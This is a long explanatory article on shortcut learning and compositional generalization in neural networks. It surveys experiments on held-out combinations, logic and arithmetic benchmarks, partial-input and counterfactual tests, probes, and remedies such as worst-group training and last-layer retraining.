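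But a low threshold has a drawback too, because links can form long chains that put two sequences in one class even if they never give the same output. With six operations, the 720 sequences fell into only 14 classes. The researchers describe two of these in detail, and the sequences in one usually ended in a different pair of operations from those in the other. Keeping whole classes out of training can therefore also keep out certain endings, which makes the test harder for another reason. The letter-replacement experiment doesn't have this weakness.

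Pruthi's team found the same pattern in a larger model working on real programs. They took six implementations of each of nine functions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and further trained Llama 3-8B to predict the programs' outputs. When four implementations of a function were in the training pool, the model usually got much better at predicting the output of the other two. Without those four, it improved only a little on most of the functions. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't just recognising names. The model did improve on a few functions without any equivalent in training, perhaps because similar code appeared under another name. The researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since they couldn't control how the programs differed.

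### Position and neighbours

A network can also learn where an operation usually occurs. If training sequences mostly begin with sorting, the network may sort badly when sorting comes fourth. *Module coverage* is how well training covers the positions and neighbours that each operation has in the test. Pruthi's team measure the mismatch in positions by

D_pos = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σ_f P_test(f at j) × ln[P_test(f at j) / P_train(f at j)]

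where k is the length of the sequence, j is a position and f is an operation. Each term of the outer sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, if sorting comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences and 10 per cent of test sequences, and shifting takes the remaining places, the divergence for that position is about 1.76. It is zero when the proportions match, and infinite when the test puts an operation somewhere it never appeared in training. A similar measure, D_pair, compares how often each operation directly follows each other one.

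Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as D_pos rose. Part of the drop occurred because skewing the positions also cut the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to as few as 50. After the researchers accounted for this, the effect on the string operations was smaller but still clear. Accuracy on the letter-replacement functions was less sensitive to unfamiliar neighbours and dropped only when some pairs were missing from training altogether.

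### Does it help to show the intermediate steps?

Pruthi's team also trained networks to write down the result of every operation before the final answer. With the letter-replacement functions, these networks were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length, while the networks trained only on final outputs had scored zero. The intermediate results show what each function does by itself, so a network doesn't have to infer it from the combined effect.

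The networks still depended on what the training data covered. When the number of operations changed, they did well only if it stayed close to the number used in training. They also took shortcuts where the data allowed it. On the string operations, they sometimes gave the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate results, which checking only the final answer would have missed. They never did this with the letter-replacement functions, where no two sequences were equivalent.

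Writing a proof doesn't always help a model reach the right answer. In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020), models that answered directly did better on some problems than models that wrote a proof first. One possible reason is that most of the proofs were invalid and led the models that wrote them to wrong answers.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found a case where showing the intermediate steps prevented learning. They made artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other. If training shows that going left from state 2 leads to state 1, then going right from state 1 must lead to state 2, even if the network has never seen that move. Detkov and Thomson held out moves that followed from the others in this way.

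All the networks trained on the same two-step paths, but only some saw the state in the middle of each path. Those networks stayed at chance on the held-out moves, except in a trivial world where the actions were identical. The others averaged 96 per cent accuracy across worlds where actions undid each other, could be done in either order, or combined into a third action. A network that sees the middle state can look up each move separately and doesn't have to learn how the actions relate. About 64 per cent of these networks' wrong answers gave the destination of a different action from the same state.

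This doesn't contradict Pruthi's results. In her team's experiment, the parts were the operations, and the intermediate steps showed them. In Detkov and Thomson's experiment, the network saw most of the parts directly and had to work out the missing ones from how the others fit together.

Hiding the middle state also had limits. Networks trained on two-step paths got 95 per cent of held-out moves right when the move followed directly from observed ones. This fell to 49 per cent when they first had to infer another held-out move, and to 15 per cent when they needed one more round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49 per cent to 95 per cent, but none of the networks learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

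The researchers tried the same idea on language models, using family facts about renamed people. They trained some models on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". When asked for a person's grandparent, models trained on the first phrasing gave almost no correct answers. Those trained on the second, which comes close to stating the answer, were right about 73 per cent of the time. In an artificial world with the same structure, removing the paths that gave such hints lowered accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent, so hints explain much, but not all, of the success.

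A network may also learn the intermediate steps without being shown them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that must follow a chain and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. The paper proves that the transformer learns to move along the chain one step at a time if a large enough share of the training problems are short. Short problems may matter because a correct answer to a long problem is weak evidence that the steps were correct. In this task, a model that takes a wrong step still has an even chance of reaching the correct answer.

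Another option is to divide the task outside the network. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) say today's language models are still unreliable at combining familiar skills. They trained a system in which a language model writes code that splits a long text and passes the pieces to other calls of a model. After training on short tasks, the system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Each call still dealt with something familiar, even though the full task was new. The same language model, trained without the surrounding system, often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

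### Current models on logic

Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning do much better on SimpleLogic than BERT, which dates from 2018. Roy's team tested several models, without further training, on 3,600 problems with depths from 0 to 11, and then on another 3,600 with meaningless strings such as "a#d}" in place of the adjectives. Both sets used the same kind of logic, so someone who followed the rules would do equally well on both.

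| model | ordinary words | random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% | 53% |

GPT-5's result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only pick up statistics on such problems. The number of rules almost never determines the answer, so counting them would not produce a perfect score. However, the researchers didn't repeat the switch from RP to LP that had revealed BERT's reliance on statistics. GPT-5 also took about 90 hours to complete a test that Claude finished in 14.

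Claude's drop of 28 points suggests that it relied partly on the words. Some of the drop may have occurred because random characters are awkward for a language model to read and reproduce, and a model received a 0 whenever it failed five times to give a usable answer.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave models problems made of either-or statements, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team". The model has to decide whether all the statements can be true together. Each statement is equivalent to two if-then rules. In this example, if Ann isn't on the blue team, Bob is on the red team, and if Bob isn't on the red team, Ann is on the blue team. The statements can't all be true exactly when some claim leads through these rules to its opposite, and the opposite leads back to the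 claim. An ordinary computer program can check this quickly.

The table shows how often three of the seven models correctly recognised that the statements conflicted.

| number of statements | Qwen3-Next | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 81.7% | 56.7% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

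Llama, which isn't a reasoning model, labelled the statements compatible almost every time. It therefore scored 100 per cent when ten statements really were compatible, and a test with only compatible statements would have made it look perfect. But it could produce an arrangement that satisfied the ten statements in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

The decline of the two reasoning models is harder to interpret. Reliance on length alone doesn't explain it. Each extra statement can only make a conflict more likely, so a model that relied on length would have correctly called the long problems conflicting. The longer problems may just have been harder, since more statements can mean a longer chain of implications to follow. In other tests, Es-sebbani's team saw performance drop sharply when they changed a problem's structure but kept its surface statistics fixed. That points more to trouble following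 the structure than to reliance on the number of statements.

Models can also be marked wrong for following textbook logic too strictly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models were near-perfect where everyday reasoning follows textbook logic and did much worse where the two differ. The paper measures agreement with everyday reasoning, so some of these errors may be valid deductions that most people wouldn't make.

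### Altered arithmetic problems

Arithmetic word problems allow a similar test. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school problems, and GSM-Symbolic (2024) turns some of them into templates with changeable names and numbers. It also reports that a model's accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent when problems included one extra clause that looked relevant but wasn't. For example, a question about how many apples there are might mention that five of them were small. A model that has learned to use every number in the question will subtract the five.

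This kind of error hasn't disappeared. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives a single example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 trying to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), every model in a preliminary test was less accurate on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Part of such a drop may come from models having memorised the original problems, which have been public for years.

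The choice of problems can also exaggerate a drop in accuracy. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in problems that a model had already solved. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving any version of any problem. Its score on the problems it has already solved is 100 per cent by definition, and its score on the altered versions will be about 90 per cent, even though the new numbers made the problems no harder.

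Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, using seven kinds of alteration at five levels each. A model "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80 per cent of its score on the original problems. The stronger of the four models coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped well with irrelevant and padded context, while GPT-4o-mini collapsed on it. Reliance on surface details had become much weaker in the better models, at least for problems as easy as these.

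All four models did very badly when the problem came with contradictory instructions, such as a command to ignore the question. This may have more to do with which instructions a model obeys than with its arithmetic. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one. They were much better at noticing that a question left out essential information. Nearly every problem in a school arithmetic set has a numerical answer, so always producing a number works well on ordinary tests. This looks like a shortcut of the whole-to-label kind, and it was still present in o4-mini, a reasoning model that Golsefid tested.

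Having the model write a program doesn't necessarily help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared several methods on GSM-Symbolic, and the least robust was one that turns the problem into Python code and runs it. Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but current models rarely make them on sums of this size. If the model has misread the problem, the program will do the wrong calculation, while a model reasoning in words still has a chance to notice the mistake.

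## How can one tell whether a model has learned the parts?

One of the oldest checks is the *partial-input test*, in which researchers hide part of the input and see how many questions a model can still answer. If the answer depends on two sentences, or on a question and a picture, a model that receives only one of them should do little better than guessing. The test can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires other tests.

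### Hiding part of the input

SNLI, a large collection of premises and hypotheses, has three labels, and always choosing the most common one gives 34.3 per cent accuracy. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 67.0 per cent. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more kinds of text, it scored about 53 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the most common label. In SNLI, negative words such as "nobody" were more common in hypotheses labelled as contradictions, and so was "cat", probably because many of the pictures described in the premises showed dogs.

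In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, classifiers trained on hypotheses written by language models did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on ones written by people. Hypotheses from different models may therefore contain some of the same clues.

Questions about pictures have the same weakness. VQA v2, a standard collection, pairs each question with two similar pictures that give it different answers, so the question alone should reveal little about the answer. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues found that a network given only the questions still scored 43.0 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for SAN, a widely used network that was also given the pictures.

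A high score without the picture may also come from general knowledge, because someone who knows the subject can often answer an exam question, or rule out some options, without the diagram. When *VMMU* (2025) removed the pictures from a set of Vietnamese multiple-choice questions, commercial models still scored 51.5 per cent on average, about twice the 25.9 per cent expected from guessing.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate this knowledge from patterns in the dataset. They divide a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat the process until they have tested every part. The improvement over the model's score before this training shows how much it can learn from the dataset's patterns. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space in videos, the model improved by 17.9 points.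 More than half the answers to the counting questions were "2". On MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge, the model barely improved, although GPT-4o answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the picture.

Testing an untrained model without the pictures can miss such patterns. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25 per cent on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and about the same on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the pictures. Training raised its scores by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

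Even when a task is about the match between two parts, a model may be able to solve it from one part alone. In some benchmarks, the model must judge whether a picture contains enough information to answer a question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports an AUC of 100 per cent from the question text alone on one of them, because the benchmark's designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or filling in templates. On another, the image alone gave 100 per cent, because covering up information had left visible traces.

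The wrong answers can also reveal the right one. RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, shows a three-by-three grid missing its last panel and offers eight possible answers. Each wrong answer differs from the correct one in a single property. If the correct answer was a large dark triangle, the others might include a small dark triangle, a large light triangle and a large dark square. Choosing the most common size, shade and shape therefore gives the correct panel, and networks given only the eight answers solved most of the puzzles.

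A repaired version, I-RAVEN, builds its eight answer panels from every combination of two values for each of three properties. Each value then appears in four panels, so none is the most common. Networks that saw only the answers fell to about chance (12.5 per cent). The repair removed this shortcut, but a network could still find others that involve the grid.

### When neither part gives the answer away

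A partial-input test can miss a shortcut that involves both parts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The table shows the label for each pair of code words.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | follows | neither | contradicts |
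| **C in premise** | contradicts | follows | neither |
| **E in premise** | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. A network that learns this table has to use both sentences, but it needs only one word from each and can ignore what the sentences mean.

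Feng and colleagues also found shortcuts of this kind in the original SNLI data. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1 per cent from the hypothesis alone and 74.6 per cent when it also received the last noun of the premise. With the extra word, it therefore solved about 15 per cent of the examples it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the premise was reduced to "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people near cameras in the training sentences were often smiling.

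### Changing the mix of examples

Another test keeps the task the same but changes how often each kind of input appears. A model's accuracy is

Σₓ P(x) × c(x)

where P(x) is how often input x appears and c(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A model that answers every input correctly will score 100 per cent however researchers choose P. A drop shows that the model's errors are concentrated in inputs that have become more common. Those inputs may simply be harder, so it helps to compare problems of similar difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared logic problems at the same proof depth.

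Agrawal and colleagues applied a severe version of this test to visual question answering. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as "What color is the" and "white", and put each group in either the training set or the test set. They also made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions appeared in training questions. For example, the training set might contain white dogs and plates, and the test set black ones. A model that had learned to answer "white" to questions about colour would do badly on the test set.

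The new division is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The table shows percentage scores for networks trained separately on the old and new divisions.

| network | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| question only | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 |

SAN lost 27 points, as many as the network that never saw the pictures. Neural Module Networks build a different network for each question from reusable modules, but they still lost 24 points, so designing a network around parts didn't stop it from relying on the usual answers.

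VQA-CP is easy to game, however. For most kinds of yes-or-no question, the answer that is common in training is rare in the test, and vice versa. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes a method that ignores the picture, reads the opening words of the question and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83.3 per cent on yes-or-no questions and 49.3 per cent on questions about numbers, better than any published method in the comparison.

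On data like the training data, the same method scored only 55.4 and 11.1 per cent. Most researchers would not have noticed this, because they checked ordinary performance by retraining their models on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced. Many also chose their settings using the VQA-CP test set, which can unintentionally favour the same trick. The paper recommends testing one trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on questions with many possible answers, where guessing rarely works.

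### How new is a new combination?

The most direct test of compositional generalization uses combinations absent from training. But Pruthi and colleagues found, with sequences of operations, that a nominally new combination can amount to something the network has already learned. Researchers therefore need to measure how new the test combinations are and check that the parts remain familiar.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) provides one way to test this. It calls the primitive elements *atoms* and the ways of combining them *compounds*. Suppose a model is trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test questions use the same atoms in different compounds.

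To compare the training distribution P with the test distribution Q, they calculate

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of item k in training and testing. The result is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, and for compounds it is 0.1.

Suppose half the training images are red squares and half are blue circles, while half the test images are red circles and half are blue squares. Each colour and each shape is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination appears in both, so the compound divergence is 1. Now suppose 10 per cent of the images in each set show the other set's two combinations in equal numbers. The atom divergence is still 0, but the compound divergence falls to about 0.15. With α = 0.5 it would be 0.4. The smaller value of α gives more weight to whether a combination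 occurs in training at all than to how often it occurs.

Keysers and colleagues used the measure to divide CFQ, a collection of about 239,000 generated questions, mostly about films. A network has to translate each question into a database query. The atoms are the rules that generated the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. The researchers looked for divisions with the largest possible compound divergence, about 0.7, while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

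Three standard networks scored 97 to 99 per cent on a random division of CFQ but 15 to 19 per cent on these divisions, despite having about 96,000 training examples. They often left out part of the question, such as the adjective "female". Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same relationship holds for networks designed for compositional generalization.

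The measure also shows that a simpler definition of "new" can be misleading. In one division of the data, no query pattern appeared in both training and testing, yet the compound divergence was only 0.008 because the new patterns contained almost the same smaller combinations as the old ones.

Some of the errors behind a low score may come from query length, because the test queries in the high-divergence divisions were longer on average than the training queries. But length explained much less of the variation in accuracy than compound divergence did. Examining the wrong answers can also help explain a low score. Ahn and colleagues did this by counting how many named a familiar pair.

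The form of the answer also matters. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a yes-or-no task where a network decides whether a query matches a question. The researchers took the wrong queries from trained networks' mistakes, because less plausible ones would have made the task easy enough to solve without composition.

### Changing one part

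Partial-input tests don't show whether a model given the full input uses the clues. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* tested three such models on SNLI. The best scored 93.4 per cent on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7 per cent on those it got wrong. The paper concludes that such models rely heavily on the clues.

There is another way to read these figures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that

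accuracy of full model − accuracy of partial model = gains − losses

where gains are the examples that only the full model gets right and losses are those that only the partial model gets right. Here the gains come to about 24 points and the losses to about 4. A network that merely copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have had no gains at all. The examples without obvious clues may also be harder for other reasons.

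A *counterfactual test* gives more direct evidence by changing one part of an input and keeping the rest the same. For example, the first-image rule for adding digits gives the correct sum, 1, for the pair (0,1). If the second image changes from a 1 to a 3, the correct sum becomes 3, but the rule still gives 1.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made changes of this kind by hand. They took examples that a simpler model could solve from clues in part of the text, then rewrote the rest so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer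 and get every changed example wrong.

They tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 600 changed examples, half of them from SNLI. It scored between 76 and 90 per cent on five of the six possible changes of SNLI label, but only 42 per cent on changes from "neither" to "follows". That figure comes from just 50 examples, but it is a clear exception to the paper's general conclusion that the model uses the premise. RoBERTa had learned to use both sentences, though the clues may still have influenced some answers.

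Writing such examples takes a long time. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by replacing a premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct answer is "neither". Their score is the share of the model's other answers that change after the swap:

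attentiveness = (answers that change) / (answers that were not "neither" before the swap)

Researchers replace the premise instead of deleting it because a model trained on pairs has never seen an input without a premise, and its response could just reflect the strange input. Across ten datasets, the results depended mainly on the data. Models did not always rely on a clue that was present in a dataset. GPT-3 became more accurate but less attentive as its prompt included more examples.

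A high attentiveness score is weak evidence of understanding. A random premise is usually about an unrelated subject, so a model could pass by checking whether the two sentences share any words. That model would fail on the example of the girl and her ox, because the changed premise still mentions both.

When the answer also has parts, the test should check that only the right part changes. If a red square becomes a red circle, a network should change "square" to "circle" and still answer "red". In the table of colours and shapes at the start, both combinations are in training, so this tests whether the network responds to shape. The result is harder to interpret if the red square becomes a red triangle. That combination is absent from training, so a network could notice the change of shape and still fail because the combination is unfamiliar.

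Researchers can also change a suspected cue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with models that locate the error in a recorded sequence of steps. It moves a cue but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because moving the cue may make a model less accurate without making it choose the cue's new location.

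### Reading concepts from a network's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as shape, from a network's internal activations. The network stays unchanged. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information.

Suppose a network stores colour as c and shape as s, each equal to +1 or −1, and calculates its answer from

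score = 1 × c + 0 × s

A probe can recover s with perfect accuracy even when changing s has no effect on the score. This may happen in CLIP, where information about which colour belongs to which object is present but unused.

Probes can take shortcuts too. If a shape probe is trained only on images of red squares and blue circles, it can use colour to predict shape. Researchers therefore need to test probes on red circles and blue squares. If the rule that combines the parts is known, they can also count in advance how many wrong ways of identifying the parts would still make every answer correct.

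To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can change the corresponding activations and see whether the output changes. In the example above, flipping c reverses the answer, while flipping s does nothing. The results are less clear in a large network, which may store the same information in several places. Changing one copy might then have no effect even if the network uses the concept. A large change can also produce activations that never occur naturally, which causes the same problem as deleting the premise.

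### Finding shortcuts automatically

All these methods are easier to apply when researchers already suspect a particular shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for one in the network's mistakes. If a classifier calls some land birds "waterbirds", their images may share a feature unrelated to the birds, such as water in the background, with images of real waterbirds.

Their method looks for a small set of directions in the network's internal vectors that could hold such features. If v is the vector for an image and the columns of a matrix A are the directions, the part of v that lies along them is

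s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training adjusts A so that the classifier predicts "waterbird" from s alone, both for real waterbirds and for the land birds it misclassified, while a penalty keeps s close to v. The features in s are therefore enough to produce that prediction.

But the shared features may be legitimate. A land bird might really look like a waterbird, in which case the classifier made an understandable mistake about the bird. The method also needs images that expose the shortcut. If every waterbird is on water and every land bird is on land, a classifier that uses the background makes no mistakes for the method to use.

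*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts that people can read. It gives a language model training examples without labels and asks it to propose surface patterns as short programs that return true or false. A program might check whether the hypothesis contains "never". The system then runs the programs on the labelled data and keeps those that predict a label in two separate samples.

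In MultiNLI, the odds that a hypothesis is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never". If a third of the hypotheses without "never" are contradictions (odds of 1 to 2), then about 59 per cent of those with it are. This correlation is in the data, and a classifier may or may not rely on it.

The system therefore checks each classifier separately. It first looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and tests whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. If so, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and another language model checks the result. For each pair of versions, the system calculates

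Δp = p(label | rewritten example) − p(label | original example)

where the label is the one that the pattern predicts. A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern made the classifier less likely to choose it.

By this test, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns and RoBERTa on 6, although both were trained on the same data. RoBERTa did not use the patterns that predicted contradiction. In a separate experiment on review sentiment, the system found patterns that predicted the label but none that the classifiers used. A search for correlations alone would have counted all of these patterns as shortcuts.

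The causal evidence has limits. When an example contains several patterns, the system normally removes them together, so the results don't always show which one caused the change. The rewriting may also alter something else that the checking model doesn't detect. And the search covers only patterns that a language model proposes, so the sentiment classifiers may have used shortcuts that it never tested.

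## Do the general remedies for shortcuts work on composed inputs?

Researchers have developed many ways to stop a network from relying on a shortcut, but mostly for tasks with one label and one misleading cue, such as a bird and the background behind it. These methods often work well when the training data contain a few exceptions to the shortcut. With composed inputs, the data may contain none, because the exceptions are the combinations left out of training.

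### Giving rare groups more weight

Waterbirds, a standard test for these methods, consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. A network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the type of bird, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. Researchers divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

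The simplest remedy is *reweighting*, which changes how much each group counts in training:

Σ_g w_g × L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the network's average loss on group g, and w_g is the weight that researchers give the group. *Worst-group training*, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

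minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

This objective has little effect if the network can memorise every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa's team therefore also tried stopping training early, before the network fitted all the examples. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| dataset | ordinary, full training | worst-group, full training | ordinary, stopped early | worst-group, stopped early |
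|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A network that can't memorise every training example has to get some wrong. Ordinary training lowers the average loss by getting rare groups wrong. Worst-group training prevents this, but it needs a group label for every training example, so somebody has to know the shortcut in advance.

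### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) uses training data from several *environments*, such as photographs from different countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand on grass in 80 per cent of the pictures from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. The connection between cows and grass varies between the countries, but cows have the same shape in both.

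They also give a numerical example. A quantity y equals x₁ plus some noise, and x₂ equals y plus noise with a variance of 1. If the noise in y has variance v, the best linear prediction of y is

(x₁ + v × x₂) / (v + 1)

When v is 10, the weight on x₂ is 0.91, and when v is 20, it is 0.95. A prediction from x₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments. IRM looks for a predictor of this second kind, which needs no adjustment from one environment to another. Its practical version minimises

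Σₑ [Lₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Lₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

where Φ is the network's output, Lₑ is the loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope other than zero means that multiplying the outputs by a slightly different number would lower the loss in that environment.

Invariant risk minimization became known for its results on coloured MNIST digits like those in the gradient starvation experiment. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* tried to reproduce those results and reached over 60 per cent accuracy on the test, close to the original figure. A network using shape alone could reach at most 75 per cent. But the reproduction took many trials, and when the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same answer for every image.

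In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRM trained with one procedure had a test loss of 0.69, the same as a network that always gives both labels a probability of 50 per cent. Ordinary training did worse, at 1.44, because it relied on colour. The paper proposes a rival method, but its result agrees with the failures in the reproduction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended rule even on very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training.

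### Retraining only the last layer

A network that follows a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird's habitat. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, although some of this ability may have come from pretraining on ImageNet.

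Their method keeps the trained network's features h(x) and replaces only its final layer. They fit the new layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are the same size, by minimising

average loss(w · h(x), y) + λ × Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where w contains the new layer's weights. The penalty encourages the layer to ignore features that it doesn't need.

The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training after deleting examples until the groups are equal in size. In CivilComments, a network has to identify toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims can act as shortcuts.

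| dataset | ordinary | balanced subset | worst-group training | last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | not reported | 69.9 | 70.1 |

These figures are the best argument for the general remedies. Where researchers knew the groups and every group had some examples, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by less than 5 points. Even deleting most of the data worked well on Waterbirds, where a balanced subset has only 224 images. Much of the improvement on Waterbirds therefore comes from balancing the groups.

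Retraining the last layer can't add features that the network lacks. When shape and texture pointed to different answers, an ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent. When a whole network was trained on those images, the figure was 81.4 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues also retrain the last layer, but without group labels. Having found features that seem to act as shortcuts, they minimise

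λ × (loss using all features) / (loss using only the shortcut features)

The new layer therefore has to answer correctly from the full set of features while answering badly from the suspected shortcuts.

### Learning from a biased model

Another way to manage without group labels is to train a deliberately weak model first. A small network tends to learn the shortcut and get the exceptions wrong. A method called Just Train Twice then trains a second network, giving more weight to the examples the first got wrong.

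*Product of experts* instead combines the two models' probabilities during training:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_biased(y | x)

Researchers train the main model so that this product is correct, then use the main model alone. Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 50 per cent, and the biased model gives "contradiction" 90 per cent because the hypothesis contains "never". The product then also gives "contradiction" 90 per cent. The error is 0.1 if "contradiction" is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. The size of each training step depends on this error, so the main model learns nine times as much from an example where the shortcut fails.

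*Confidence regularization*, a milder method, makes the main model less confident on examples that are easy for the biased model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared these methods using BERT on three sentence-pair tasks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| method | in-distribution test | out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
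| ordinary training | 87.8 | 50.7 |
| product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8 | 62.2 |
| confidence regularization | 87.2 | 62.3 |
| last layer retrained | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| worst-group training | 87.1 | 63.2 |
| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 |

InterpoLL mixes the internal vector of a typical example with that of an exception that has the same label. The paper that reports its lead also introduced the method, so other researchers need to confirm the result. The five established methods are within about 2 points of one another, and all improve greatly on ordinary training. On a separate set of stress tests, however, those five gained at most 1.6 points, so their benefits may not extend far beyond the shortcuts they target.

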